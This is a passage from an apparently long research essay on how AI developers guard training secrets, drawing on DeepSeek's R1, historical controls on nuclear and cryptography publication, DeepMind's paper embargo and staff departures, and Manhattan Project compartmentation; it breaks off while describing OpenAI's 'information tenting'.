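Another possibility is that rivals didn't need a leak to get the idea. According to *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, reinforcement learning on chains of thought was an obvious idea that people had discussed many times in 2022 and 2023. The post then raises the question of why nobody had done it sooner on a large scale. A possible answer is that the method needs a strong model to start from. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements", and it made substantial progress only after moving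 to larger ones. If so, several developers could have reached the method at about the same time, once they had strong enough models. Google and Alibaba also released reasoning models within a few months of o1, but that timing would fit this explanation or copying from OpenAI.

DeepSeek may also have trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details. Yann LeCun of Meta thought DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

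Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages in their training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them on purpose. The training data for R1's base model ended in July 2024, so those answers should have come from models older than o1. They also applied their method to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the exam, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version.

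This is good evidence that the method works without copying o1. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have tried the method on such a scale if OpenAI had kept quiet. One sentence in the paper could mean that DeepSeek ran the small experiment before o1's launch, but it is ambiguous and doesn't date the experiment. An earlier experiment would be much stronger evidence of independent discovery. Public release dates can't settle the question, but dated internal records of when and why the team began could.

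### Working out a secret from harmless details

A rival can sometimes combine several published facts to estimate a figure that nobody has disclosed. Suppose it wants to know how much computation a developer used to train a model, and finds these four figures:

| Figure | Where the rival finds it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A construction firm's press release about the data centre | 20,000 |
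| Running time | An engineer's podcast interview | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds |
| Top speed of each chip | The manufacturer's data sheet | 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Utilisation, the share of that speed the developer achieves | A paper by the developer's systems team | 40% |

The rival multiplies them:

training compute = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation

The result is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If a supplier then mentions that the model has 400 billion parameters, the rival can estimate that the developer trained it on about 26 trillion tokens. Each of the five sources may have thought its own figure was harmless.

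Such an estimate can easily be wrong. The engineer may have been talking about a different model, or the developer may have used only half of the chips in the building. Even a correct estimate reveals little beyond how much the developer spent on training.

The running time is more worth hiding than the utilisation. A rival that doesn't know the utilisation can guess something between 30% and 50%, so its highest estimate will be only 1.7 times its lowest. If it doesn't know the running time, it might have to consider anything from 30 to 120 days, a fourfold range. The developer would therefore gain more by asking the engineer not to mention the 90 days than by withdrawing the paper.

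This kind of reasoning can justify hiding anything, because any fact might combine with some other fact and nobody can prove that it won't. American agencies have used the argument, known as the mosaic theory, to refuse requests for records that look harmless on their own. An AI developer could use it to withhold information about safety problems.

One way to limit the argument is to ask whoever wants to withhold a fact to name the other facts a rival would combine it with, the conclusion the rival would draw, and how much less certain the rival would be without the withheld fact. The running time passes this test, but the utilisation mostly fails it. A reviewer may not know what a rival has already found, but the test at least lets someone else check the reasoning.

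### What a recipe leaves out

Some knowledge is hard to disclose even on purpose. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none of the scientists he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

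Some laser builders deliberately withheld details from visiting rivals, while others didn't know which details mattered. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. Someone could build a working laser with a short lead without realising that its length mattered, and so not think to mention it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers at American weapons laboratories told them how much the work relied on judgement, which newcomers learned from experienced colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make such weapons, even if the documents survived.

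They also pointed to how long other countries took to build a bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their close copy until August 1949. Los Alamos had needed a little over two years to design and test the original. The comparison probably overstates the importance of skill, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors.

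AI researchers also have skills learned through practice. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* passage in which one researcher says a handful of leading researchers have "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. According to the same passage, researchers from rival companies have lived together in San Francisco and discussed promising papers at home. A company that lacks these skills can get them fastest by hiring people who have them.

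Software is much easier to copy than a laser. An engineer with a stolen copy of a developer's training code can run it without understanding every choice in it. Collins's finding about lasers therefore applies better to papers and conversations than to stolen files.

It also suggests that a recipe helps a close rival most. DeepSeek's staff had been training large models for some time and could probably have used a hint that would have meant little to a start-up. Some advantages don't come with the recipe. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. A rival could know exactly how they do this but not have the users it requires.

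### When nobody recognises the value

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, which gave a better way to calculate how radio waves scatter from an object's edges. The US Air Force translated it in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft maker Lockheed, saw that it could help him predict how visible an aircraft made of flat panels would be on radar. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, wrote in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994) that Ufimtsev's work was central to the design of the F-117 stealth aircraft.

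A Soviet censor probably couldn't have known to stop the book. He would have had to foresee that computers would be able to compare large numbers of aircraft shapes, and that somebody would want to fly a shape as awkward as the F-117's. Much of the value came from what Lockheed added. Soviet aircraft designers could read the book years before Lockheed did, and they built nothing like the F-117.

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer is a similar case in AI, since OpenAI used the design for the models behind ChatGPT. But both this paper and Ufimtsev's work are famous because somebody found a use for them. For each there must be thousands of papers that never helped a rival, and a reviewer who withheld everything that might prove as useful as these two would approve nothing for publication.

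### How soon rivals find out anyway

If rivals would soon discover most things on their own, a leak shortens a developer's lead only slightly. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how fast industrial secrets spread. Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew that a firm had decided to develop a product or process. Within about a year, they generally had detailed information about how a new one worked.

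Mansfield counted information that reached rivals by any route, including lawful ones such as hiring staff or taking a product apart. He measured when rivals had the information, not when they could use it. A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to track how ideas spread between firms, and found typical lags of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is the time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared models by their scores on a general index of ability and found that the lag had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. The best open model it covered, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

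The gap between open-weight models and the frontier varies with the test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, Epoch had found an average of four months across its overall index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers can more easily prepare for tests they can see.

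A single method can help a rival catch up quickly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek's V3 model was almost ten months behind when it came out in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released the next month, roughly matched a version of o1 from that December.

These figures also start from the day a closed model went on sale, though its developer may have had the method for much longer. R1 came out four months after o1's launch but 14 months after the first leak about OpenAI's project.

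The size of the gap can't show how much leaks contribute. A short gap could mean that secrets leak constantly, or that nothing leaks and capable teams keep finding the same answers because they work from the same papers on similar chips. Rivals can also test a finished product or train on its outputs.

Looking at who narrowed the gap is slightly more informative. *How far behind is open-source AI?* names DeepSeek, Kimi, Z AI and MiniMax, all Chinese. If rivals caught up mainly through gossip in San Francisco, the list would probably include American open-weight developers. But this is weak evidence, because Chinese companies may put more effort into open models, and some may have other ways of obtaining secrets.

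The details of a rival's work would be better evidence that it used a disclosed detail. Two teams that solve the same problem separately will often agree on the main idea, but they are less likely to choose the same arbitrary setting or include the same unnecessary step. A rival might also have had help if it never tried an approach that looked promising to everyone else but failed. An investigator would usually need the rival's internal records to find these signs.

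Even if rivals are only three months behind, a leak can save them more than three months, because the gap already includes the effect of any leaks that have happened. If rivals would have been nine months behind without those leaks, the leaks have shortened the leading developer's lead by six months.

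## Reviewing, delaying and limiting publication

A developer that knows which details would help a rival can try to keep them out of print by reviewing its researchers' papers before release, asking for changes, delaying some papers and blocking others. Physicists and governments tried all of this decades before AI companies did. Their experience gives some idea of whether such controls stop disclosure, how much they hinder research and whether scientists accept them. Acceptance matters because many of these controls relied on scientists' voluntary cooperation.

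### Szilard's appeal for silence in 1939

The physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew how to start one. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists disliked secrecy on principle, and they thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he had in mind then wouldn't work.

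In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was safer to assume that one would happen.

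Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying fission, but his letter was easy to ignore. He said he would cable him if the Americans agreed on a plan, and weeks passed without a cable. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and didn't mention secrecy. In March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that month, Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a more careful plan:

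- Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first.
- The journals would delay printing them until publication was clearly safe.
- Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Only the French had not agreed, and in early April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

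He believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. As far as he knew, only two refugees with little standing at Columbia were behind the plan, and he doubted that every laboratory would stick to it. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced the French result. His team might also have trouble raising money to develop nuclear energy if other laboratories published first. An AI developer that publishes to impress investors has a similar reason to distrust an agreement not to publish.

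Later in April the French estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That may overstate its chances, since Fermi and others at Columbia were reluctant, and copies circulating in four countries might have reached Germany anyway. But only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment at the time, so their silence might have delayed everyone else by some months. The attempt did almost no harm to research because it collapsed within weeks.

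### A committee that promised later credit

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he later persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

Szilard realised that withholding papers was hardest on people like Anderson. He told a government committee that a physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to give up publishing "without being offered some compensation", and he suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. The committee left the matter to the physicists.

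That spring Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send fission papers that might be harmful to publish to a committee of scientists. The committee let harmless papers through and showed the others only to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, and to compensate authors for the delay by printing the original dates and acknowledging their public spirit. Authors who cooperated would have to wait for recognition but could still claim to have been first.

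The editors agreed. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and stressed that it was entirely voluntary. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. The war was probably the main reason for the change, since German troops were by then pursuing what was left of the French army. Breit was also better placed than Szilard to persuade American editors. It is therefore hard to know how much the promise of credit contributed.

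| Result | What happened in 1940 | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's calculations for a reactor | Szilard withheld them | They suggested that a reactor could work |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurement of carbon | Fermi withheld it at a senior colleague's request | It showed that carbon was suitable for a reactor |
| Louis Turner's prediction of a new fissionable element, later named plutonium | Turner delayed it at Szilard's request | It described the easiest route to a bomb |
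| Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's production of neptunium | They published it in June | It was the first step towards plutonium |

The carbon measurement is the best argument for this kind of secrecy. The type of reactor they had in mind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. It might have made no difference, because Germany would still have had to build the reactor and extract plutonium from it. But the figure would have corrected a mistake that held the Germans back, which makes it much more valuable than most single measurements.

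McMillan and Abelson published the neptunium result because they didn't see its connection with fission, so a rule that researchers must submit any paper they think is sensitive would not have caught it. Someone who knew about Turner's work could have spotted the problem, but a reviewer that well informed would know many secrets, which is itself a risk.

Breit's promise would be easy to copy in AI. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of a secret paper, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. When the developer released the paper, anyone could check that the text matched the code, which would show that the paper existed when the code was published. This would protect the researcher's claim to priority, but it wouldn't help her get a job before the paper was released.

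### What Flerov noticed

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that both sides in the war must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin arguing that the Soviet Union needed its own project. The Nuclear Museum says he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, a senior physicist who later led that project.

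Flerov learned that others were probably working on a bomb but not how to build one. Fermi had kept the carbon figure out of print and Turner had delayed his paper, and both results were more useful to a bomb designer than the news that a project existed. Breit's committee could hardly have hidden the lack of publications by approving more papers. Smyth noted that the committee soon had almost none to review, because most American physicists had joined the war effort. Soviet spies were also reporting on Western research, so it is hard to judge how much difference Flerov's letter made.

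A developer that withholds papers on only one method may draw attention to it, especially if the team used to publish regularly. Withholding everything about its main models would make any one missing paper less noticeable, but would keep many more researchers from publishing. A compromise is to keep publishing less important results from the same team.

### The NSA and two hundred papers on codes

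The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When university researchers began to develop powerful new methods of encryption in the 1970s, the first official reactions alarmed them. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two incidents.

In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. A Senate committee later found he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them legally.

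The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office didn't explain its decision or say how long the order would last. It withdrew the order after protests.

In 1980 a group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel began to look for a compromise. It considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not properly assess the need for secrecy. It recommended a voluntary system:

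1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any requested change or delay as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses three.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

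By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems with two. By 1984 researchers had submitted about 200, and the NSA had challenged nine. Authors changed six and withdrew the other three.

The review therefore prevented some disclosures, though outsiders can't tell how much the three withdrawn papers would have revealed. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get past the review, partly because journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency. A researcher with such a result would also have the most to gain from publishing quickly, and she didn't have to send her paper to the NSA.

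Review seems to have done little harm to research. USACM (1994), a policy committee of American computer scientists, reported that the NSA had made few requests and that academics had not felt imposed upon. It found no long-term chilling effect. Davida's fear of compulsory review had not come true after 14 years.

The NSA may even have won some trust by helping researchers. Landau (1988) described how the American government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by three Israeli computer scientists, who had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already presented the invention at conferences. The NSA apparently stepped in to get the order lifted. It had good reason to, since the order could no longer keep the invention secret and was annoying the researchers whose cooperation the NSA needed.

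Wallerstein warned that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and problem papers were rare. The NSA also used cryptography and had the expertise to judge the papers. A government office that tried to review all AI papers would have none of these advantages, but a developer that reviews only its own papers has most of them. It employs people who understand the work and know what it wants to protect. Unlike the NSA, it also has products to sell, so its researchers may suspect it of using review to hide bad news. Letting researchers appeal to people outside the product team could reduce that suspicion.

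### The night before a conference in San Diego

American officials handled an optics conference much less carefully. In August 1982, the night before a society of optical engineers was to open a large meeting in San Diego, the Commerce Department sent the society's officers a telegram warning that some talks might break export rules. Under pressure from the Defense Department, authors withdrew more than 90 of about 500 papers, according to *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, a newspaper report from the time.

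None of the papers was classified, but about 18% were withdrawn, 12 times the proportion in the NSA's review. Optics has many military uses, so the officials may have had more to worry about, but they could hardly have discussed each paper properly with its author in the time available.

The intervention kept those talks off the programme and also affected people who had nothing to do with the meeting. After what had happened in San Diego, experts invited by two other societies to give unclassified talks on military uses of optical fibres thought they had very little chance of getting approval.

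### The Corson report

That year a panel of 19 people, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined how far the government should restrict scientific communication. It included a former head of the NSA, a former senior defence official and several university presidents. The National Academies published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it from universities or open science.

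The university presidents had an interest in that conclusion, but the former officials had no obvious interest in it. The panel was more concerned about the know-how a foreign visitor might gain by working on an American project for a long time. This fits Collins's finding that laser builders needed both written instructions and contact with people who had working lasers.

The panel recommended against restricting a piece of university research unless it met four conditions. The right-hand column adapts these conditions to a developer deciding whether to withhold a paper.

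| The panel's condition | A developer's version |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications | A rival could use the result within months |
| It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | The paper explains how to build a better model |
| It would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit | It would save a rival a lot of time or computing power |
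| America is the only source, or other countries that have it protect it equally well | No other developer has published it or is likely to soon |

A paper would be held back only if it met all four conditions, so most research would be released. A study of how often models give dangerous advice would usually fail the second condition. A training method that DeepSeek has already described would fail the fourth, however valuable it was. The fourth condition is the hardest to judge, because a developer doesn't know what its rivals have found in secret.

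For research that met all four conditions but didn't need to be classified, the panel proposed a mild form of review. The author would send the manuscript to the publisher and the funding agency at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of its restrictions. If a developer published a similar count of the papers it had delayed or blocked, recruits could see how strict it was.

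The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It thought America's lead came from doing good research quickly, and that controls would slow that research by making it harder for scientists to build on each other's work. This argument is strongest when the leader learns more from open exchange than its rivals do. An AI developer whose main rivals have stopped publishing has less to gain from open exchange.

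### Deciding before the work begins

On September 21, 1985, President Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive on federally funded research. Fundamental research was to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to classify the work. Agencies had to consider whether to classify research before awarding a grant or contract for it.

The directive didn't end the dispute because it left in place the export laws that officials had relied on in San Diego. It also doesn't bind a private company that pays for its own research. But a developer could adopt the idea of deciding early what to keep secret. If a manager says at the start that a project will stay secret for a year, a researcher can ask for something in return or choose another project. She has much more reason to feel cheated if she learns this after writing the paper.

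Nobody can be sure what a project will discover, so a developer that decides early would still need a way to stop an unexpectedly sensitive paper. It could reserve this power for exceptional cases and explain its reasons, as the NSA tried to do.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google DeepMind was known for publishing its best work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had introduced a tougher internal review and an embargo of up to six months on some papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarised the report, described several kinds of paper that the company delayed or blocked:

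- Papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models
- Comparisons in which Gemini did worse than its competitors
- Some papers on weaknesses in other AI systems, which might have made DeepMind look hostile

Only the first kind clearly contains technical secrets. Google may lose customers over a paper showing that Gemini did worse than a rival on some test, but such a paper usually won't help anyone build a model. These accounts came from current and former employees, some anonymous and unhappy. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research.

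How much lead time an embargo protects depends on how soon rivals would get the method some other way:

extra lead time = the shorter of the embargo and the time until rivals would otherwise have the method

A six-month embargo protects four months of lead time if rivals would have found the method in four months, and six months if they would have needed a year. Six months is a sensible length for many methods, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on many tests. It would be too short for a breakthrough and pointless for a method that rivals already know.

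A six-month embargo may delay a researcher by more than six months. Suppose she finishes a paper in May, in time for the deadline of a conference held in December. An embargo until November makes her miss that deadline. If she waits for the next year's conference, she will present her work 19 months after finishing it instead of seven. She could post it online in November or choose another conference, but a rival team may have published the same idea by then. Unlike Breit's committee, an embargo doesn't protect her claim to have been first unless the developer also certifies the paper's date.

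No public evidence shows whether the embargo has kept any method from a rival, but some researchers have described how it affected them. One told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was a "career killer", much as LeCun had said when Apple banned publication. Others said the restrictions had led them to leave.

### Why people left DeepMind

In August 2026 the British firm Zeki Data published figures that seem to support those complaints. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

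DeepMind was still gaining staff, and its ratio of hires to departures could have fallen without more people leaving. If it hired 1,200 people and lost 100 in one year, then hired 200 and lost 100 in another, the ratio would drop from 12 to 2 because it hired fewer people.

Comparing companies is also tricky, because a company that grows quickly has to hire many people for each one who leaves:

hires per departure = 1 + (growth rate ÷ departure rate)

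The table uses the growth rates since 2022 that Zeki reported and assumes that every company loses 10% of its staff each year.

| Developer | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure if 10% left each year | Hires per departure, according to Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 | 22 (2025) |

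The companies would rank in the same order even if their employees were equally likely to leave. Departure rates probably differ, but we can't tell by how much from these figures because they cover different periods. Zeki also relied on public information about 20,900 people at ten companies, and may have missed some staff.

Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures. Rivals such as Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise sharply in value once the companies went public. Morale was falling, and staff were frustrated about Google's position in the AI race.

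Many also disliked the turn from open-ended research to products. A former engineer said people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. According to ITdaily, teams working on Gemini products then got more resources than research teams. The publication rules were part of the same change, so even someone who left because of it might not know how much the rules contributed to their decision.

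The timing proves little, because Nolan gives DeepMind's ratio for two quarters more than three years apart, and almost anything that changed in between could explain the difference. The press reported the rules about two years after the first of those quarters, but approval had already been getting harder for some time, so it is unclear when the change began.

Some of Zeki's other figures fit the publication theory slightly better. Specialists in language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year, but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was growing stronger in robotics and machine learning for science. One would expect this pattern if the new rules, which were strictest for generative AI, drove people away, but also if rivals paid most for experts in language models.

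The leavers' destinations are evidence against this. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep important training methods secret, so people who went there to work on such methods probably didn't gain much freedom to publish. Better evidence would come from comparing researchers whose papers DeepMind blocked with colleagues of similar seniority in the same field whose papers it approved, but probably only DeepMind has the records.

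If the rules do drive researchers away, they may also defeat their own purpose. An embargo keeps a method out of print for six months, but the researcher who developed it can take her skills to a rival much sooner. She may also remember the failed experiments she left out of the paper. The developer should therefore weigh the lead time it expects to gain against even a small increase in the chance that she leaves. Stern's biologists accepted about a quarter less pay for jobs that let them publish, so the developer might also have to pay her more to stay.

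### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

In March 2025, a few weeks before the *Financial Times* report, Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, announced in *Career Update* (2025) that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic for a year. He said that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules.

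Carlini believes research on security flaws should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make AI secure and no company will work it out alone. He also wants papers to state results plainly, without promotional language or legal hedging. He said DeepMind's leadership did not share either view, though he praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

His account is stronger evidence than Zeki's ratio that publication rules can make someone leave, because he named them as his reason at the time. But it is only one side of a dispute, and he chose not to publish the details of his complaints. He was also unusual in being able to leave over what he called a mild annoyance, and he had possible funders for a new non-profit. Someone with fewer options might have stayed and published less, which no count of departures would show.

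Carlini accepted some secrecy, and joined Anthropic, another company that keeps its training methods to itself. He said Anthropic treats safety as research and publishes it, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but treats training the best models as product development and doesn't publish that. He believed this only after spending more than 20 hours talking to people there, from founders to junior researchers. He admitted that he had received special assurances and didn't know whether others would get them.

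### Publishing safety work and withholding training methods

Anthropic's approach resembles the Corson panel's, since it strictly controls work that would help a rival build a model and leaves other research more open. Albergotti had described the same division at Anthropic a year before Carlini joined. DeepMind's reported rules don't follow this division, because they could block a security paper that would embarrass a company without helping a competitor. Anthropic's approach removes most of the drawbacks of secrecy for someone like Carlini, but far fewer for a researcher whose best work is a faster way to train models.

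The division is hard to apply to methods that improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models better behaved and much more useful, so a rival would have found a paper on it valuable under either heading. Even a paper purely about safety may have to explain how the developer trained the model being tested. The reviewer can often solve this by removing a figure or testing a public model instead, just as ServiceNow uses public datasets in its papers. Two-thirds of the cryptography papers that the NSA challenged needed only changes.

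Commercial interests can also affect what a developer counts as safety work. For example, the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment concerned both a serious risk and a commercial advantage. A company that sincerely promises to publish its safety work can still classify difficult cases in whichever way suits it.

An appeal would be most useful in cases like these. The employer could require the reviewer to state what a rival would gain from the paper, and have someone outside the product team decide whether that was convincing. Making the company's model look bad would not be a good enough reason to withhold a paper, so the employer would find it harder to use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. An author who lost her appeal would still know that her employer had a reason to keep the work secret.

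## Limiting access, rewarding secret work and managing departures

Reviewing papers doesn't stop a researcher from telling a friend secrets over lunch or remembering them when she changes jobs. To reduce these leaks, a developer can limit what she learns, give her credit that doesn't depend on publication, warn her about people who try to get secrets out of her, and plan for her departure. Secret projects have tried all of these measures, but very few have measured the results.

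### Need to know in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project for the Army, built his security system on two rules, quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. People could have classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. They worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers divided up the blueprints for the production plants so that no person saw much of the whole. They also split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could easily guess the purpose.

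In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the laboratories in Chicago and at Los Alamos, New Mexico, agreed on what their scientists could tell each other. They could exchange information only if it would help the work at both places. The agreement listed the people who could take part and the topics they had to avoid, such as the timetable. To discuss the most sensitive matters, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago.

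Secrets still got out. The project's security staff carried out more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks they uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance of the rules, and they found only about 100 instances of espionage.

Few secret projects have left any count of ordinary leaks, so these figures are valuable. They suggest that careless people greatly outnumbered spies, but they don't show how many of the careless were trying to impress someone. They are also a poor guide to the damage. The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos, although they listened to telephone calls and read the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a spy who was there with the British team, probably did more harm than hundreds of careless remarks.

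### The seminar that Groves disliked

Groves wanted the same rules inside Los Alamos. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 after about a month, complaining that compartmentation meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

The next month Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where the staff could discuss technical problems across teams. The physicist Hans Bethe had suggested it, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it could improve security, because people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves gave way for the sake of morale and unity, but he banned discussion of production schedules or work at other laboratories. The Nuclear Museum calls this openness an exception that stayed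 "inside the fence".

Nobody measured how much the stricter rules hindered work everywhere else. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that America could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. He said scientists had failed to realise they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs because the facts they needed to combine were in different compartments. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics and couldn't know what would have happened without it, so his figure of 18 months is a guess.

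But the problem he described is plausible, and people with less of a grudge also worried about it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free to see work outside their own compartments. British scientists complained that the rules were already making efficient work impossible. They also found that the Americans used compartmentation as an excuse to withhold information from them, much as a company might use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

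Compartmentation limits what each spy or gossip can reveal, but it restricts the people at the centre least. The Soviet successes at Los Alamos were the most damaging of the war, and they did not depend entirely on the colloquium. Fuchs was working on the bomb, so under any rules he would have needed much of what he passed on. Soviet agents also got technical information from the laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley, where scientists were supposed to know only about their own part of the project.

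### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI called restricting projects to cleared employees "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reported that while the company was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, only colleagues with access could discuss the project with the team.

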